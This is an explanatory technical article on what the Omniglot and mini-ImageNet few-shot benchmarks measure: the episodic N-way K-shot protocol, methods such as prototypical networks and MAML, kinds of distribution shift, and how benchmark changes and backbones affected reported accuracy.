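# What the Omniglot and mini-ImageNet few-shot benchmarks measure, and how well they test robustness to distribution shift

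## What is a few-shot benchmark, and which shifts could it test?

Few-shot classification means sorting images into classes when a model has only a few labelled examples of each class, often one or five. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from hundreds or thousands of pictures of each, and it cannot name anything outside that list. Many applications lack that much labelled data. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) gives rare species, medical images of uncommon conditions and fraud detection as examples.

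A few-shot benchmark consists of a collection of labelled images, a split of its classes into training and test classes, and a procedure that turns the test classes into many small classification problems. Researchers have long used two standard collections, Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, to compare methods. Omniglot holds 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Mini-ImageNet holds 100 classes of small colour photographs, with 600 per class. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) selected these photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. How well a high score indicates that a method will also cope with unfamiliar material depends on the distribution shift in the test, which is the difference between the distribution a model learned from and the distribution it faces afterwards.

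### The N-way K-shot protocol

Few-shot benchmarks split training and test data by class. Researchers may hold back all the dog pictures for testing, for example, rather than only some of them as in ordinary machine learning. They train a model on the base classes and test it on the novel classes. They use a third group, the validation classes, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Mini-ImageNet is usually split into 64 base, 16 validation and 20 novel classes.

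Testing then runs in episodes. One episode is one sampled task, and it goes as follows.

1. Draw N classes at random from the novel classes and number them 1 to N. The numbers are temporary: class 3 of this episode may be class 1 of the next, or may not appear in it.
2. Draw K images of each class. These N × K labelled images form the support set, the only labelled examples of the novel classes that the model may learn from within the episode.
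3. Draw a fixed number of further images of each class. These form the query set, and none of them is in the support set.
4. Have the model assign every query image to one of the N classes. At test time the true labels of the queries serve only for scoring.
5. Record the share of correct answers, discard whatever the model took from this support set, and draw again.

The benchmark score is the average of these shares over many episodes. A 5-way 1-shot episode with 15 queries per class has five labelled images and 75 to classify. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, averaged over 600 such episodes on mini-ImageNet. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, also ran 600, but with 16 queries per class. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, ran 10,000 for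 each trained model. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, formally define such an average as an estimate of expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Authors usually report a confidence interval with the average.

A large number of episodes can make a benchmark seem more varied than it is. Twenty novel classes can form 15,504 different sets of five, and the images for each set can be drawn in a huge number of ways, but every episode still draws its classes from the same twenty.

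A model that guesses at random gets 1/N of the queries right, which is 20% in a 5-way task and 5% in a 20-way task. Raising N adds wrong answers to choose from, and raising K adds examples of each class, so a score is hard to interpret without both numbers. The letters vary between papers. *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025), for example, uses K for the number of classes and N for the number of examples.

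The protocol also doesn't specify whether a method may use the other queries in an episode when classifying one of them, and this affects scores. An inductive method classifies each query image on its own, while a transductive method uses all the unlabelled queries together and can exploit how they cluster. Both follow the rule about labels, but transductive methods have more information, so researchers comparing the two need to report which type each method is.

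### A worked episode

Neural networks compare images by their embeddings rather than pixel by pixel. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, and the network that produces it is called the backbone. Real embeddings have dozens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses only two, so that every image is a point on a plane. The example is a 3-way 2-shot episode with two queries per class, and all its coordinates are invented.

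The support images of class A lie at (1, 1) and (3, 1), those of class B at (6, 3) and (8, 3), and those of class C at (2, 6) and (4, 8). Averaging each pair gives one prototype per class: A at (2, 1), B at (7, 3) and C at (3, 7). Each query then goes to the class with the nearest prototype. Squared distances are enough to find the nearest one. For the query at (4, 3), the squared distance to prototype A is (4 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 8.

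| Query | True class | Squared distance to A | to B | to C | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | A | 1 | 26 | 26 | A |
| (4, 3) | A | 8 | 9 | 17 | A |
| (7, 5) | B | 41 | 4 | 20 | B |
| (5, 6) | B | 34 | 13 | 5 | C (wrong) |
| (3, 6) | C | 26 | 25 | 1 | C |
| (1, 5) | C | 17 | 40 | 8 | C |

Five of the six answers are right, so the episode scores 83%, against a chance level of 33%. The query at (4, 3) was only narrowly assigned to A, but it counts as much as the query at (2, 2), which was a clear case. Accuracy doesn't measure these margins, although a small change in the images could change the answer for the close query.

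### Four methods that recur

The example uses the rule from prototypical networks, the method of Snell and colleagues. For each class k, the method computes the prototype c_k, the mean of the embeddings of that class's support images. The probability that a query x belongs to class k is proportional to exp(−d(f(x), c_k)), where f(x) is the embedding of x and d is the squared Euclidean distance. For the query at (4, 3), with distances of 8, 9 and 17, the probability of class A is about 73%. The network does not change when new classes arrive. All learning happens earlier, when training on the base classes shapes f so that images of one class land close together. With this distance, the method amounts to a linear classifier on the embedding, a deliberately simple rule that leaves little room for overfitting to a handful of examples.

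Matching networks, from Vinyals and colleagues, keep the support images separate. The prediction for a query is a weighted vote, ŷ = Σ a(x, x_i) y_i, where y_i is the label of support image x_i and the weight a(x, x_i) grows with the similarity of the two embeddings. The weights add up to one. The original version measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between embeddings, and an optional extension lets each image's embedding depend on the rest of the support set. Laenen and Bertinetto use squared Euclidean distance instead, which changes the result of the worked episode. The support image nearest to the query at (4, 3) is the B image at (6, 3), at a squared distance of 4, while the nearest A image is at 5. B wrongly wins with about 73% of the vote, and the episode score drops to four out of six with the same embeddings. With one support image per class, the prototype is that image,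 so matching and prototypical networks are equivalent if they use the same distance. Relation networks, a related method that appears in several comparisons, replace the fixed distance with a small learned network.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduces MAML, a method that does change the network in each episode. MAML looks for initial network weights θ from which a few steps of ordinary training on a support set lead to a good classifier. One inner step computes θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on the support set (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) and α is the step size. The outer step then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on the query sets of several training tasks and adjusts θ to reduce the sum of these losses. MAML therefore optimizes how well the weights perform after adaptation, whereas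 conventional pre-training optimizes how well they perform before it. Differentiating through the inner gradient step takes a lot of computation, so many implementations use a first-order approximation that leaves out the second derivatives.

The fine-tuning baseline has no components designed specifically for few-shot tasks. In their version, Chen and colleagues first train a network to classify all the base classes in the ordinary way. They then freeze the backbone, discard the final layer and fit a new classifier for the N novel classes to the support set, using 100 training iterations per episode. A variant, Baseline++, scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a learned vector for that class, which pushes images of the same class closer together. Other implementations let the backbone change too. If the baseline scores about as well as the other methods,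 good scores may come mostly from a good embedding rather than from any skill at learning from few examples.

### Episodic training

Matching networks, prototypical networks and MAML are meta-learning methods, which train a model on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe meta-learning as improving a learning algorithm over many learning episodes and note that researchers have used the term inconsistently. Vinyals and colleagues state the principle behind its usual form in few-shot classification: "test and train conditions must match".

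Training uses the same format as the test. At each step, the procedure draws a few base classes, samples a support set and a query set from them, and has the model label the queries using the support set. It then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct labels. Unlike in testing, the model therefore learns from the query labels. Training runs for thousands of these episodes, with different classes from those in the test.

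The benchmark does not require training to match testing. It fixes the test procedure but lets researchers use the base classes as they like, so the fine-tuning baseline is a legitimate entry. Even researchers who support training on episodes have relaxed the requirement that these match the test. Snell and colleagues kept the number of support images per class the same in training and testing, but trained with 60 classes per episode on Omniglot and with 20 or 30 on mini-ImageNet, where the test has five. They conjectured that harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions.

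Laenen and Bertinetto raise the more basic objection that training in episodes wastes useful comparisons. A training episode with 20 classes, and five support images and 15 queries per class, contains 400 images. Prototypical and matching networks learn only from comparisons between a query and the support set, which yields 1,500 pairs of images of the same class. The same 400 images contain 3,800 such pairs. On this view, an episode is an ordinary batch of training images with more than half of the useful comparisons left out.

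The matching principle prepares a model for a test of known form, but it doesn't address robustness to changes in the form or content of the tasks. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that when the test tasks diverge far from the training tasks, "the model will not work".

### Four kinds of shift

P_train(T) is the probability distribution from which training tasks T are drawn, and P_test(T) is the corresponding distribution for test tasks. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) defines each task as a distribution over pairs of a support set S and a query set Q. In a 5-way benchmark, choosing five classes fixes the task, and drawing images of them produces one episode of it. The benchmark score estimates the average accuracy over tasks from P_test(T) and over episodes of each task. Evaluation is in-distribution if P_train(T) = P_test(T) and out-of-distribution if they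 diverge.

To measure how much a shift lowers performance, we compare the score under P_test(T) with a second score, on fresh tasks without the shift. We also have to choose which shift to study, since at least four kinds are possible.

**New classes from the same source** are the shift that Omniglot and mini-ImageNet test without modification. In Omniglot, a model trains on some handwritten characters and is tested on others drawn in the same black strokes. In mini-ImageNet, it trains on 64 classes of photographed animals and objects and is tested on 20 more from the same photo collection. Training tasks, drawn from P_train(T), use only base classes, while test tasks, drawn from P_test(T), use only novel ones, so the two distributions share no tasks. Setlur and colleagues therefore call the test out-of-distribution, whereas Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call it in-domain because the images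 look so alike.

**A new kind of image.** In cross-domain few-shot learning, the novel classes come from a different source than the training classes. Chen and colleagues trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on photographs of bird species from a separate dataset. The BSCD-FSL benchmark tests a much larger shift. Models again train on mini-ImageNet, but *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) describes test tasks involving diseased crop leaves, satellite pictures of land use, skin lesions and chest X-rays. None of these images shows an everyday object, and a backbone that has learned to detect fur and wheels may have few useful features for them.

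**Altered images or labels within a task.** The standard protocol draws a class's support and query images from the same pool. *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues, 2021) instead studies support-query shift, in which image conditions differ between the two sets of one task. In its illustration, the support images carry noise and the query images have altered contrast. A system could face this shift in practice if its owner labels a few pictures on the day of installation and the camera then ages or the light changes.

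If the change lowered the second coordinate of every query in the worked episode by 3 and left the support set alone, both C queries would lie nearest to prototype A and be misclassified. The B query that was wrong before would, by chance, now be classified correctly, so the score would fall only from five to four out of six.

Support-query shift is a mismatch between the support and query sets within a task, so it can occur even if P_train(T) = P_test(T), provided that the training episodes contain the same mismatch. Bennequin and colleagues rule out that easy case by using different image alterations in training and testing.

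Labels can be corrupted as well as images. Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) point out in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* that even a small support set may contain mislabelled samples. Few-shot methods have few correct examples to offset such an error, since one mislabelled image contributes a fifth of a five-shot prototype and all of a one-shot prototype.

The mix or format of tasks can change while the classes and images stay the same. For instance, some tasks may become more common. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) observe that training for the best average lets a model neglect rare or difficult tasks, which hurts performance if those tasks are frequent in use. For example, a model that is 90% accurate on easy tasks and 50% accurate on hard ones averages 86% when there are nine easy tasks for every hard one. If the proportions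 are reversed, the same model averages 54%. They propose training for the smallest possible loss on the worst task, which protects against every re-weighting of the training tasks but gives no such guarantee for tasks that lie outside any mixture of them.

The format of the tasks can also shift. Standard episodes always have the same N, and the same K for every class. In *Meta-Dataset* (2019), Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues object that real problems vary in both, and their benchmark draws tasks with up to 50 classes and unequal numbers of support images per class. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (2021) studies this imbalance specifically and notes that it can affect the query set too. A prototype rule works with any number of classes. MAML usually has a final layer with exactly N outputs, so Triantafillou and colleagues had to initialize that layer to zero in every episode to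 run it on tasks of varying size.

Real tests often combine these shifts. Using the full ImageNet collection, Vinyals and colleagues removed all 118 dog classes from training and then built the test episodes from dogs alone. This changed both the classes and how they were mixed, because training episodes had contained random sets of classes, while every test episode required the model to tell dog breeds apart. They suspected that the change in mix hurt performance, and proposed training on sets of similar classes to check.

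## What does Omniglot measure?

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot to compare how people and machines learn a new concept from one example. It set five tasks that a single model should perform. Most few-shot research has since used only one of them, classification, and usually in an easier form, so an Omniglot score means little unless we know which version of the test was used.

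### The drawings

The characters come from 50 alphabets on the website omniglot.com, including scripts of natural languages, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, and scripts invented for television shows or video games. Lake and colleagues showed the printed characters to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to copy each one as accurately as possible with a mouse or trackpad. Twenty people drew each of the 1,623 characters, for a total of 32,460 drawings. The variation within a class therefore reflects how people copy a printed shape with these devices, which may differ from variation in practised handwriting.

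Each drawing is available as a black-and-white image of 105 × 105 pixels and as a recording of the pen's position over time, which preserves the number, order and direction of the strokes. Few-shot researchers mostly use only the images.

The original split assigns whole alphabets to training or testing. Thirty "background" alphabets, with 964 characters, supply the base classes, and the other 20, with 659 characters, supply the novel ones. The division was random, except that the background set had to include the six most common alphabets, among them Latin, Greek and Korean. Lake and colleagues also defined two small background sets of five alphabets each, because most people know only one or a few alphabets.

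The five tasks are:

1. Recognize a new character after seeing one example of it.
2. Divide a new character into strokes, in a plausible drawing order.
3. Draw new examples of a character after seeing one.
4. Invent new characters that fit a given alphabet.
5. Invent new characters freely.

### The original classification test

The first task is a 20-way 1-shot test within one alphabet. Lake and colleagues took ten of the evaluation alphabets and chose 20 characters from each. In every trial, the model sees one query image and 20 support images, one per character, and picks the character that matches the query. One person drew the support images and another drew the query. Each alphabet has 40 trials, for a total of 400, so one trial changes accuracy by 0.25 percentage points.

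Guessing gives an error rate of 95%. Comparing the shapes of the centred images directly, with no learning, gives 38.8%. Forty people had an average error rate of 4.5%, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, treat as an upper bound on human error because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

### Bayesian Program Learning

Lake and colleagues built their own model for the five tasks, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The model has three levels. A character type ψ specifies the strokes, their rough shapes and how each one attaches to earlier strokes. A token θ is one particular drawing of that type, with the small deviations of a human hand. The image I is the ink that results. For one drawing, the joint probability is

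P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ).

The model learns these distributions from the background characters, using the pen recordings as well as the images. It sorts about 55,000 pieces of strokes into 1,250 basic movements, then estimates which movements tend to follow each other, where strokes start, and how widely drawings of the same character vary. At test time it receives only images and classifies a query as follows.

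1. Thin the lines of a support image to a width of one pixel and trace them in many different ways, each a candidate drawing program. Keep the five most probable programs.
2. Adjust each program to the query image by shifting and bending its strokes, without changing which strokes there are.
3. Compute how probable the query is under the adjusted programs. A program that must bend its strokes implausibly far gets a low score.
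4. Repeat the comparison in the other direction, fitting programs for the query to the support image, and combine the two scores.
5. Assign the query to the character with the highest combined score.

BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, or about 13 mistakes in 400 trials, compared with 18 for people. This difference is too small to show that the model is better. Two features of the model clearly matter. Errors rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues allowed only one continuous stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they replaced the learned amount of variation between drawings with a value three times as large.

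The same programs can also draw characters. To score the other tasks, Lake and colleagues showed judges human and machine output side by side and asked which was the machine's. A score of 50% means the judges did no better than guessing. They correctly identified BPL's output 52% of the time when it drew new examples, 49% when it invented characters for an alphabet and 51% when it invented characters freely. To test how BPL divides characters into strokes, judges watched films of a person and BPL drawing the same character, and identified the machine 59% of the time.

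### How the standard test changed

Vinyals and colleagues used Omniglot to compare neural networks on classification alone, and made three changes.

1. They picked the N characters of an episode without regard to alphabet. A 20-way episode could now contain a Greek letter, a Korean one and 18 from elsewhere. Researchers call this the between-alphabet test, and the original the within-alphabet test.
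2. They trained on 1,200 characters instead of 964 and tested on the remaining 423. Lake and colleagues count 40 alphabets in the larger training set, against 30 in the original.
3. Following an earlier paper, they rotated the images by multiples of 90 degrees. Each rotated version counts as a new class, so 1,200 characters become 4,800 training classes.

They also added 5-way and 5-shot versions, which are even easier. Many later papers adopted this protocol, so their scores are not comparable with the human error rate of 4.5%, which comes from the original test.

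Lake and colleagues retrained prototypical networks for their 2019 progress report and evaluated them on the original test to measure the difference. The table gives error rates from the published version of that report, all for 20-way 1-shot classification. The variational homoencoder is a neural network that can also generate characters.

| Method | Within alphabet, 30 background alphabets | Within alphabet, 5 background alphabets | Within alphabet, 30 alphabets plus rotations | Between alphabets, 40 alphabets plus rotations |
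|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Matching networks | – | – | – | 6.2% |
| MAML | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | – | – | 4.8% |

The report gives two error rates for BPL on the same test, 3.3% in its table and 4.5% in its discussion. The 4.5% is probably a slip, because the 2015 paper also gives 3.3% for BPL, and 4.5% is the human error rate. Both figures are far below the 13.7% of prototypical networks.

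Prototypical networks make about three times as many errors as people on the test that people took. Their between-alphabet score of 4.0% appears to match human performance, but it comes from a different test.

The original test gives no sign that meta-learning works better than ordinary training. The ordinary network in the table learned to classify all 964 background characters, then classified new ones by the similarity of their embeddings. It did as well as prototypical networks with 30 alphabets and better with five. On the between-alphabet test, however, Vinyals and colleagues found that their meta-learning method reached 93.8% accuracy, against at most 72.9% for the features of an ordinary classifier. The networks differ in size and training, so this comparison is loose.

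### Why each change makes the task easier

Mixing alphabets makes the wrong answers less similar to the right one. Letters of one alphabet often share strokes and proportions, while a Braille character looks different from almost anything in another script. In the original test, all 19 wrong answers come from the same alphabet as the right one. In a 20-way episode from Vinyals and colleagues, an average of about two would, if their 423 test characters come in equal numbers from ten alphabets.

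The method in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) can isolate this effect because it does not train on any background characters. It covers the ink of a single drawing with ten overlapping blobs, samples additional points from them, and compares two characters by how well their shapes overlap. Its accuracy on 20-way tasks is 71.0% within alphabets and 84.2% across them, a difference that extra training data cannot explain.

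Training on more background characters helps a network learn which differences between drawings distinguish characters and which are just variations in handwriting. A network trained on few characters can easily mistake a wobbly line for a new shape. On the within-alphabet test, the error of prototypical networks falls from 30.1% with an average of 146 background characters to 13.7% with 964.

Rotating the existing drawings increases the number of training classes further. A letter on its side has unfamiliar proportions, and the network must learn to tell it from many other shapes. With rotations, the error on the within-alphabet test drops from 13.7% to 6.0%, but the rotations may not account for the whole drop. Lake and colleagues trained with 60 classes per episode with rotations but only 20 without them, because the unrotated alphabets had too few characters. Snell and colleagues had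 already found reason to train with many classes per episode. The last drop, from 6.0% to 4.0%, combines the effects of mixing alphabets and adding ten training alphabets.

### What a near-perfect score means

Scores on the easier versions soon approached the maximum. HyperAI's leaderboard *Few Shot Image Classification On Omniglot 5 2* lists six methods with accuracies between 99.4% and 99.9%, including prototypical networks at 99.7% and relation networks at 99.8%. Researchers can still use such a test to detect a broken method, but scores this high leave little room for a new method to show an improvement.

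Part of a high score requires no learning from other characters. Zou and Kurtz's method reaches 95.1% on 5-way 1-shot tasks with mixed alphabets, with just two settings tuned on validation data. Matching networks reached 98.1% on a similar test in 2016. Vinyals and colleagues got 41.7% by comparing pixels, so the task needs a sensible way of comparing shapes, but this need not be learned from thousands of training episodes.

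The training set holds 96,000 images, with 20 drawings of each of 4,800 classes, and only the novel classes have few examples. A near-perfect score shows that a network with this much training can match new characters, mostly from different alphabets, when people have drawn them with the same tools in the same format. It doesn't show that the network learns from little data overall. Other handwriting, such as the MNIST digits, requires a separate test.

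### Did researchers narrow the benchmark?

In 2019 Lake and colleagues acknowledged progress on classification but argued that researchers had narrowed the Omniglot challenge by dropping four of its five tasks or studying them separately. No one had tried a new algorithm on all five together. Matching networks, for instance, handle three datasets but perform only one task. Lake and colleagues think human concepts are valuable largely because people can use one concept for many purposes. Someone who has learned a character can recognize it, draw it and invent another like it.

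Their second complaint is that models train on too much data. They accept randomly distorting the training images as a rough substitute for the human visual system's existing tolerance of such distortions. They object more to counting rotated characters as new classes, because few people have seen even 30 alphabets, let alone the equivalent of 120. They want models to learn from about five alphabets, with whatever prior assumptions people bring to writing. BPL performs almost as well under this restriction, while the error rate of prototypical networks more than doubles.

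However, BPL has much of the relevant knowledge built in. Its designers specified that characters consist of pen strokes and that strokes attach in a few ways. They also trained it on recordings that the networks in the comparison never received. Lake and colleagues wrote in 2015 that "causal representations are prewired" in the model, and in 2019 they called its assumptions controversial. Someone who wants a general learning method has good reason to leave such knowledge out and test how much a system can learn from images.

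Zou and Kurtz pursue a stricter form of this aim and also do without pre-training, although they want to complement pre-trained models rather than reject them. They argue that researchers who assume pre-training is necessary should also establish what a system can do without it, and that a simple system makes it easier to trace success or failure to a particular design choice. They concede that their own method builds in the assumption that a few blobs can summarize a character. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, favour built-in structure for handwriting but accept that more generic networks may suit concepts whose origins are less clear. Photographs are one such case, since they have no strokes to recover.

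This reply justifies learning without strokes, but not changing the test. A network with no knowledge of how characters are drawn can still be tested within alphabets, and it can train on five alphabets instead of 40. Lake and colleagues' objection to the easier comparison is therefore stronger than their implication that models should share human assumptions about drawing.

### Later results on the original tasks

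Feinman and Lake tried to keep BPL's structure while learning more of it from data. Their model still draws one stroke at a time, but neural networks determine where each stroke starts, what path it takes and when the character is complete. Their output depends on what the model has drawn so far, whereas BPL treats strokes as largely independent. A single model performed four of the five tasks, all except inventing characters for a given alphabet. Its error rate on the original classification test was 5.7%, higher than BPL's but lower than those of the other models in the paper's comparison with the same background training. Feinman and Lake did not test its drawings on human judges, so the claim that many could pass as human is based only on looking at them.

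Zou and Kurtz covered a different set of four tasks, leaving out the division into strokes. Across the three drawing tasks, twenty judges identified the machine's drawings 52.3% of the time on average, which was not significantly different from chance. Its classification accuracy within alphabets was 71.0%, far below BPL's, so even a single framework can produce good drawings without being good at recognition.

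Other researchers have studied only the drawing of new examples. Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, point out that a model can produce recognizable drawings by copying the example almost exactly, so they also measured how much its drawings vary. They found that one common family of image generators sacrificed variety and another sacrificed recognizability. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, came closest to human drawings on both measures together.

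A neural network has since made fewer errors than people or BPL on the original classification test, a result Lake and colleagues had not yet seen in 2019. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, trained the network to decide whether two images show the same character. It first relates the parts of each image to one another, then compares parts across the two images. Trained on the 30 background alphabets, without rotations or pen recordings, it had an error rate of 2.5%, or about ten mistakes in 400 trials. Human-level accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require built-in knowledge of strokes.

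The paper also reports 100% accuracy, but only when the method uses the fact that each episode has 20 queries, one for each character. The method can then choose the one-to-one pairing of queries and support images with the highest total score, so a clear match for one query rules out a wrong answer for another. The human participants could not use elimination because each saw only one trial per alphabet, so the 2.5% error rate is the fair comparison with people.

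The gap in data efficiency was harder to close. With five background alphabets, the network's accuracy fell to 79%, against 95.8% for BPL. Adding rotated classes raised it to 95.1%, so whether the network nearly matches BPL in this condition depends on whether rotations count as legitimate training data. They require no new drawings, but they give the network four times as many characters as the five-alphabet condition was supposed to allow. Polis and Ilin also used ten further alphabets to decide when to stop training.

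The same approach was less successful on mini-ImageNet's photographs, where it worked but did not beat existing methods. The network attended more to similar textures than to corresponding parts of objects.

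## What does mini-ImageNet measure?

Photographs of one kind of object differ far more than drawings of one character. Two dogs of the same breed may face different ways, in different light, against different backgrounds. When Vinyals and colleagues classified images by comparing raw pixels, they got 41.7% right on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks but only 23.0% on mini-ImageNet, barely above chance. With five examples per class, they got 63.2% on Omniglot and 26.6% on mini-ImageNet. A good score on mini-ImageNet therefore requires a much better representation of the images than raw pixels. Researchers have disagreed about whether it requires anything more, such as skill at learning from few examples.

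### Construction and splits

Vinyals and colleagues picked the 100 classes at random from ImageNet and used images of 84 × 84 pixels. They kept the dataset small because experiments on the full ImageNet took a lot of engineering and equipment, whereas 60,000 small images fit in a computer's memory (about 1.3 gigabytes uncompressed) and let researchers try out ideas quickly.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and each class has a WordNet number. Hugging Face's *LOC synset mapping* lists the classes in numerical order, with animals first, then objects in alphabetical order from abacus onwards, then foods and plants. The appendix to the 2016 paper also lists its classes in numerical order. These classes were chosen at random, but they were split in that order, with the first 80 used for training and the last 20 for testing.

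At least 42 of the 80 training classes are animals, and 11 of these are dog breeds. The test classes include no animals, unless we count the people in the class "groom". According to the names in ImageNet's *browse synsets*, they include shopping cart, spindle, trombone, pineapple and head cabbage. No training class is a food or a plant. In the original test, a network trained largely on animals therefore had to tell apart objects, foods and plants.

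Most published mini-ImageNet scores use the split of 64, 16 and 20 classes from *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (Ravi and Larochelle, 2017), not the original split by Vinyals and colleagues. According to the documentation of metallic, a software library for meta-learning, Ravi and Larochelle made their own split because Vinyals and colleagues did not release theirs at first.

The standard version mixes animals and objects. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmfewshot.classification.datasets.mini_imagenet* lists its class numbers. Nine of the 20 test classes are animals, including lion, ant, king crab and three dog breeds, and the base classes include nine other dog breeds. The two versions have only about six of their 100 classes in common, and trifle, the dessert, is the only test class they share. Scores from 2016 and 2020 therefore come from two different datasets with the same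 name.

### Accuracy from 2016 to 2020

Matching networks scored 46.6% with one example per class and 60.0% with five on the original version, and 43.6% and 55.3% on the standard version. The lower scores don't show that the standard version is harder, because it has fewer training classes and the scores on the original version, from 2016, included fine-tuning on each support set. Without fine-tuning, those scores were 44.2% and 57.0%.

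*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists published scores with the backbone used for each. The table gives a selection, all for 5-way tasks, with the 2016 result added. A ResNet-12 has 12 convolutional layers with shortcut connections between them, while the earlier backbones had four layers. TADAM is a version of prototypical networks that adjusts the embedding to each task. MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to each support set.

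| Year | Method | Backbone | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Matching networks, original version | Four layers | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| 2017 | Matching networks | Four layers | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| 2017 | MAML | Four layers | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| 2017 | Prototypical networks | Four layers | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| 2018 | Relation networks | Four layers | 50.4% | 65.3% |
| 2018 | TADAM | ResNet-12 | 58.5% | 76.7% |
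| 2019 | MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| 2020 | Frozen embedding and linear classifier | ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| 2020 | The same with self-distillation | ResNet-12 | 64.8% | 82.1% |

In the table, accuracy rises over four years by 18 percentage points with one example and 22 with five, but the backbone changed along with the methods. *Overview of Deep Meta-Learning*, a chapter based on a 2021 survey by Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, plots one-shot accuracy against the backbone and finds a strong relationship. The training data also varied. Tian and colleagues note that the scores for prototypical networks come from training on the base and validation classes together.

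Many later high scores depend on backbones pre-trained on much larger image collections, which may already contain the test classes. Those scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they do not measure what a network can learn from the 64 training classes alone.

### Where the gains came from

The fine-tuning baseline makes it easier to separate the causes, because its accuracy rose while its basic method stayed the same. Chen and colleagues ran it with and without data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images). Tian and colleagues then used the same method with other settings and backbones.

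| Version of the baseline | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, four layers, no augmentation | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, four layers, augmentation | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Tian and colleagues, four layers | 55.3% | 71.6% |
| Tian and colleagues, ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Tian and colleagues, ResNet-12, self-distillation | 64.8% | 82.1% |
| Tian and colleagues, the same, also trained on the validation classes | 66.6% | 83.2% |

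With five examples, augmentation adds 8 points and the larger backbone adds another 8. Self-distillation adds 2.5 points. It trains a second network of the same design on both the labels and the first network's predicted probabilities, which carry information about which classes look alike. Adding the 16 validation classes to the training data adds about one more point.

The remaining 9 points are the difference between two four-layer networks of similar size trained on the same classes. With one example, the difference is 13 points. Tian and colleagues used a different optimizer, scaled all embeddings to the same length and fitted the final classifier differently. On the ResNet-12, the scaling alone added 2.8 points with one example and 1.0 with five. Neither team isolated the other differences, and the size of each effect might depend on the order in which the changes are made. Still, on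 these figures, the details of training and fitting mattered at least as much as the larger backbone.

Scores for prototypical networks also rose. *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* (Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) lists a later implementation that reached 71.3% on five-shot tasks with four layers and 80.5% with a ResNet-12, compared with the original 68.2%. Most of that gain came with the change of backbone. The method still uses the averaging rule from 2017, but its ResNet-12 score is higher than MetaOptNet's 78.6%. FEAT, a more elaborate method that adapts the embeddings to each task, scored 82.1% in the same list, only 1.5 points higher.

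A larger network is not always better. Tian and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50, which has about four times as many layers as the ResNet-12, and it reached only 57.6% and 73.8%. The 64 base classes, with 600 images each, may be too little data for a network of that size.

### Methods under the same conditions

To find out how much of the difference between methods would remain in a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues reimplemented six methods with the same four-layer backbone, optimizer and augmentation. They also trained all the meta-learning methods on 5-way episodes, which put prototypical networks at a disadvantage because these do better when trained with more classes per episode. Their second dataset was CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. They used 100 species for training and 50 others for testing.

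| Method | Mini-ImageNet, one example | Mini-ImageNet, five | Birds, one example | Birds, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 64.2% |
| Baseline++ | 48.2% | 66.4% | 60.5% | 79.3% |
| Matching networks | 48.1% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 75.3% |
| Prototypical networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 75.8% |
| Relation networks | 49.3% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 77.8% |

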